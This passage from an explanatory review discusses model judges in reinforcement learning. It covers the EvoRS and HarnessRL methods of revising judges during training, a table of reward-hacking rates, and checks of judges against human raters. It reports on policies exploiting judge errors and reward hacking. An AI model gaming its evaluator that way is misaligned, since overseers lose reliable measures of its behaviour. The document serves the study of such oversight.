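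Critics also argue that an evaluator can be imperfect as long as the agent can't find and exploit its errors, so how good it must be depends on the agent. The arithmetic above partly supports them. If the answers' true quality varies as much as the judge's errors do, about half of the winner's lead is real, and a wide search improves quality as well as inflating the score. The problem arises when the judge overrates a few unusual answers by far more than real improvements in quality could raise an answer's score, as gpt-oss-120b evidently did.

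There is also a practical case for evaluators. People often can't say what they want an AI system to value, but they can recognise a way of working they approve of, and an evaluator can reward it. One of Turner's defenders eventually granted that the case against evaluators isn't obvious, but still thought it safer for an agent to care about the goal itself.

Perhaps the most natural response is to improve the judge as the agent improves. Turner doubts this can work, because judging a plan is no longer easier than producing one when the agent knows how the judge works and tailors the plan to it.

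### Changing the judge during training

By 2026, several teams were trying that response. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises the whole scoring system every five training steps. A model reads the policy's recent answers and a record of how each was scored, then diagnoses what is going wrong. It proposes several changes, which may alter the criteria, how each criterion is converted into points, or how the points are combined. For example, if an answer contains invented statistics, adding a criterion about evidence may barely lower its score, but a separate penalty will lower it more. The system rescores the same answers under each proposal and adopts the one that best corrects the faulty scores without disturbing sound ones. If no proposal is an improvement, it keeps the current version.

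The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on writing and role-play. Three other models judged the quality of its answers, and a separate check counted answers that showed known patterns of reward hacking.

| Training method | Writing quality | Writing, hacked | Role-play quality | Role-play, hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| Fixed criteria for each task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
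| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| Scoring revised during training | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

With fixed scoring, reward hacking nearly doubled on writing, and role-play got slightly worse. With revisions, hacking fell below its starting level on both tasks. Using the final version of the scoring system from the first step produced quality scores of only 60.6 on role-play and 56.3 on writing, so the benefit did not come simply from ending up with a better system. Changing only the criteria also fell well short on role-play, at 61.2.

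This counts against the strongest form of Turner's doubt, since a judge that changes often can evidently stay ahead of a small policy throughout a short experiment. But the judge had 27 billion parameters to the policy's 4 billion, and an overseer can't count on such an advantage over the most capable models. Three models also produced the quality ratings, and Liu's results show that answers that mislead one model can mislead another.

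A system that revises its own judge needs a way to tell improvements from new mistakes. A rise in the policy's score is not evidence of improvement, because a laxer rubric would also raise it. When a revision is meant to stop the policy from earning points through a spurious criterion, *HarnessRL* (2026) regrades the recorded answers and accepts the revision only if their scores fall. It also uses separate model calls to diagnose the problem, propose a revision and decide whether to accept it, so no call approves its own suggestion.

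Even so, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and a judge that keep adapting to each other can settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. It concludes that judges still need preference data from people. Revising the judge can correct errors once they are found, but a model that checks for errors will miss those that fall in a blind spot it shares with the judge.

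### Policies that people have rated

Reading the policies' answers is the obvious way to break out of this circle. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends periodic audits by experts, and argues that developers should test a judge both on a fixed benchmark and after a policy has trained against it. Few studies do this with people. Even large improvements are often measured by model judges alone. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) had the policy do the long reasoning and scored its answers with an ordinary scalar reward model. Their policies gained 3 to 7 points on three chat benchmarks over policies trained in the same way without thinking. Models judge all three benchmarks, one of which is Arena Hard.

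*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a blind test in which human raters compared a policy's answers from before and after training. The majority of raters preferred the trained policy's answer in 50.7% of comparisons and the original's in 8.7%, and called the rest ties. The majority verdict of four model judges favoured the trained policy in 63.3% of comparisons and the original in 13.3%. The human raters therefore agreed that the training had helped, but they picked a winner less often than the model judges did. The raters were not experts and the test was small, and the researchers treat it only as a rough check.

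*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) tested a judge on answers from policies trained on another model judge's scores. Its three authors rated the harmfulness of 150 answers without knowing which model had written them or how the judge had rated them. They compared each author's ratings, and the judge's, with the average of the other two authors' ratings. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.807 for the authors and 0.786 for the judge, and the judge ranked the answers about as well as an author did. But in two of the settings it tended to rate the answers as less harmful than the authors did, so the team uses it to track changes during training and not to measure how harmful the answers are. The authors also gave the judge the same definitions of harm they used, which makes close agreement easier to achieve than it would be with an overseer who had not written the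 judge's instructions.
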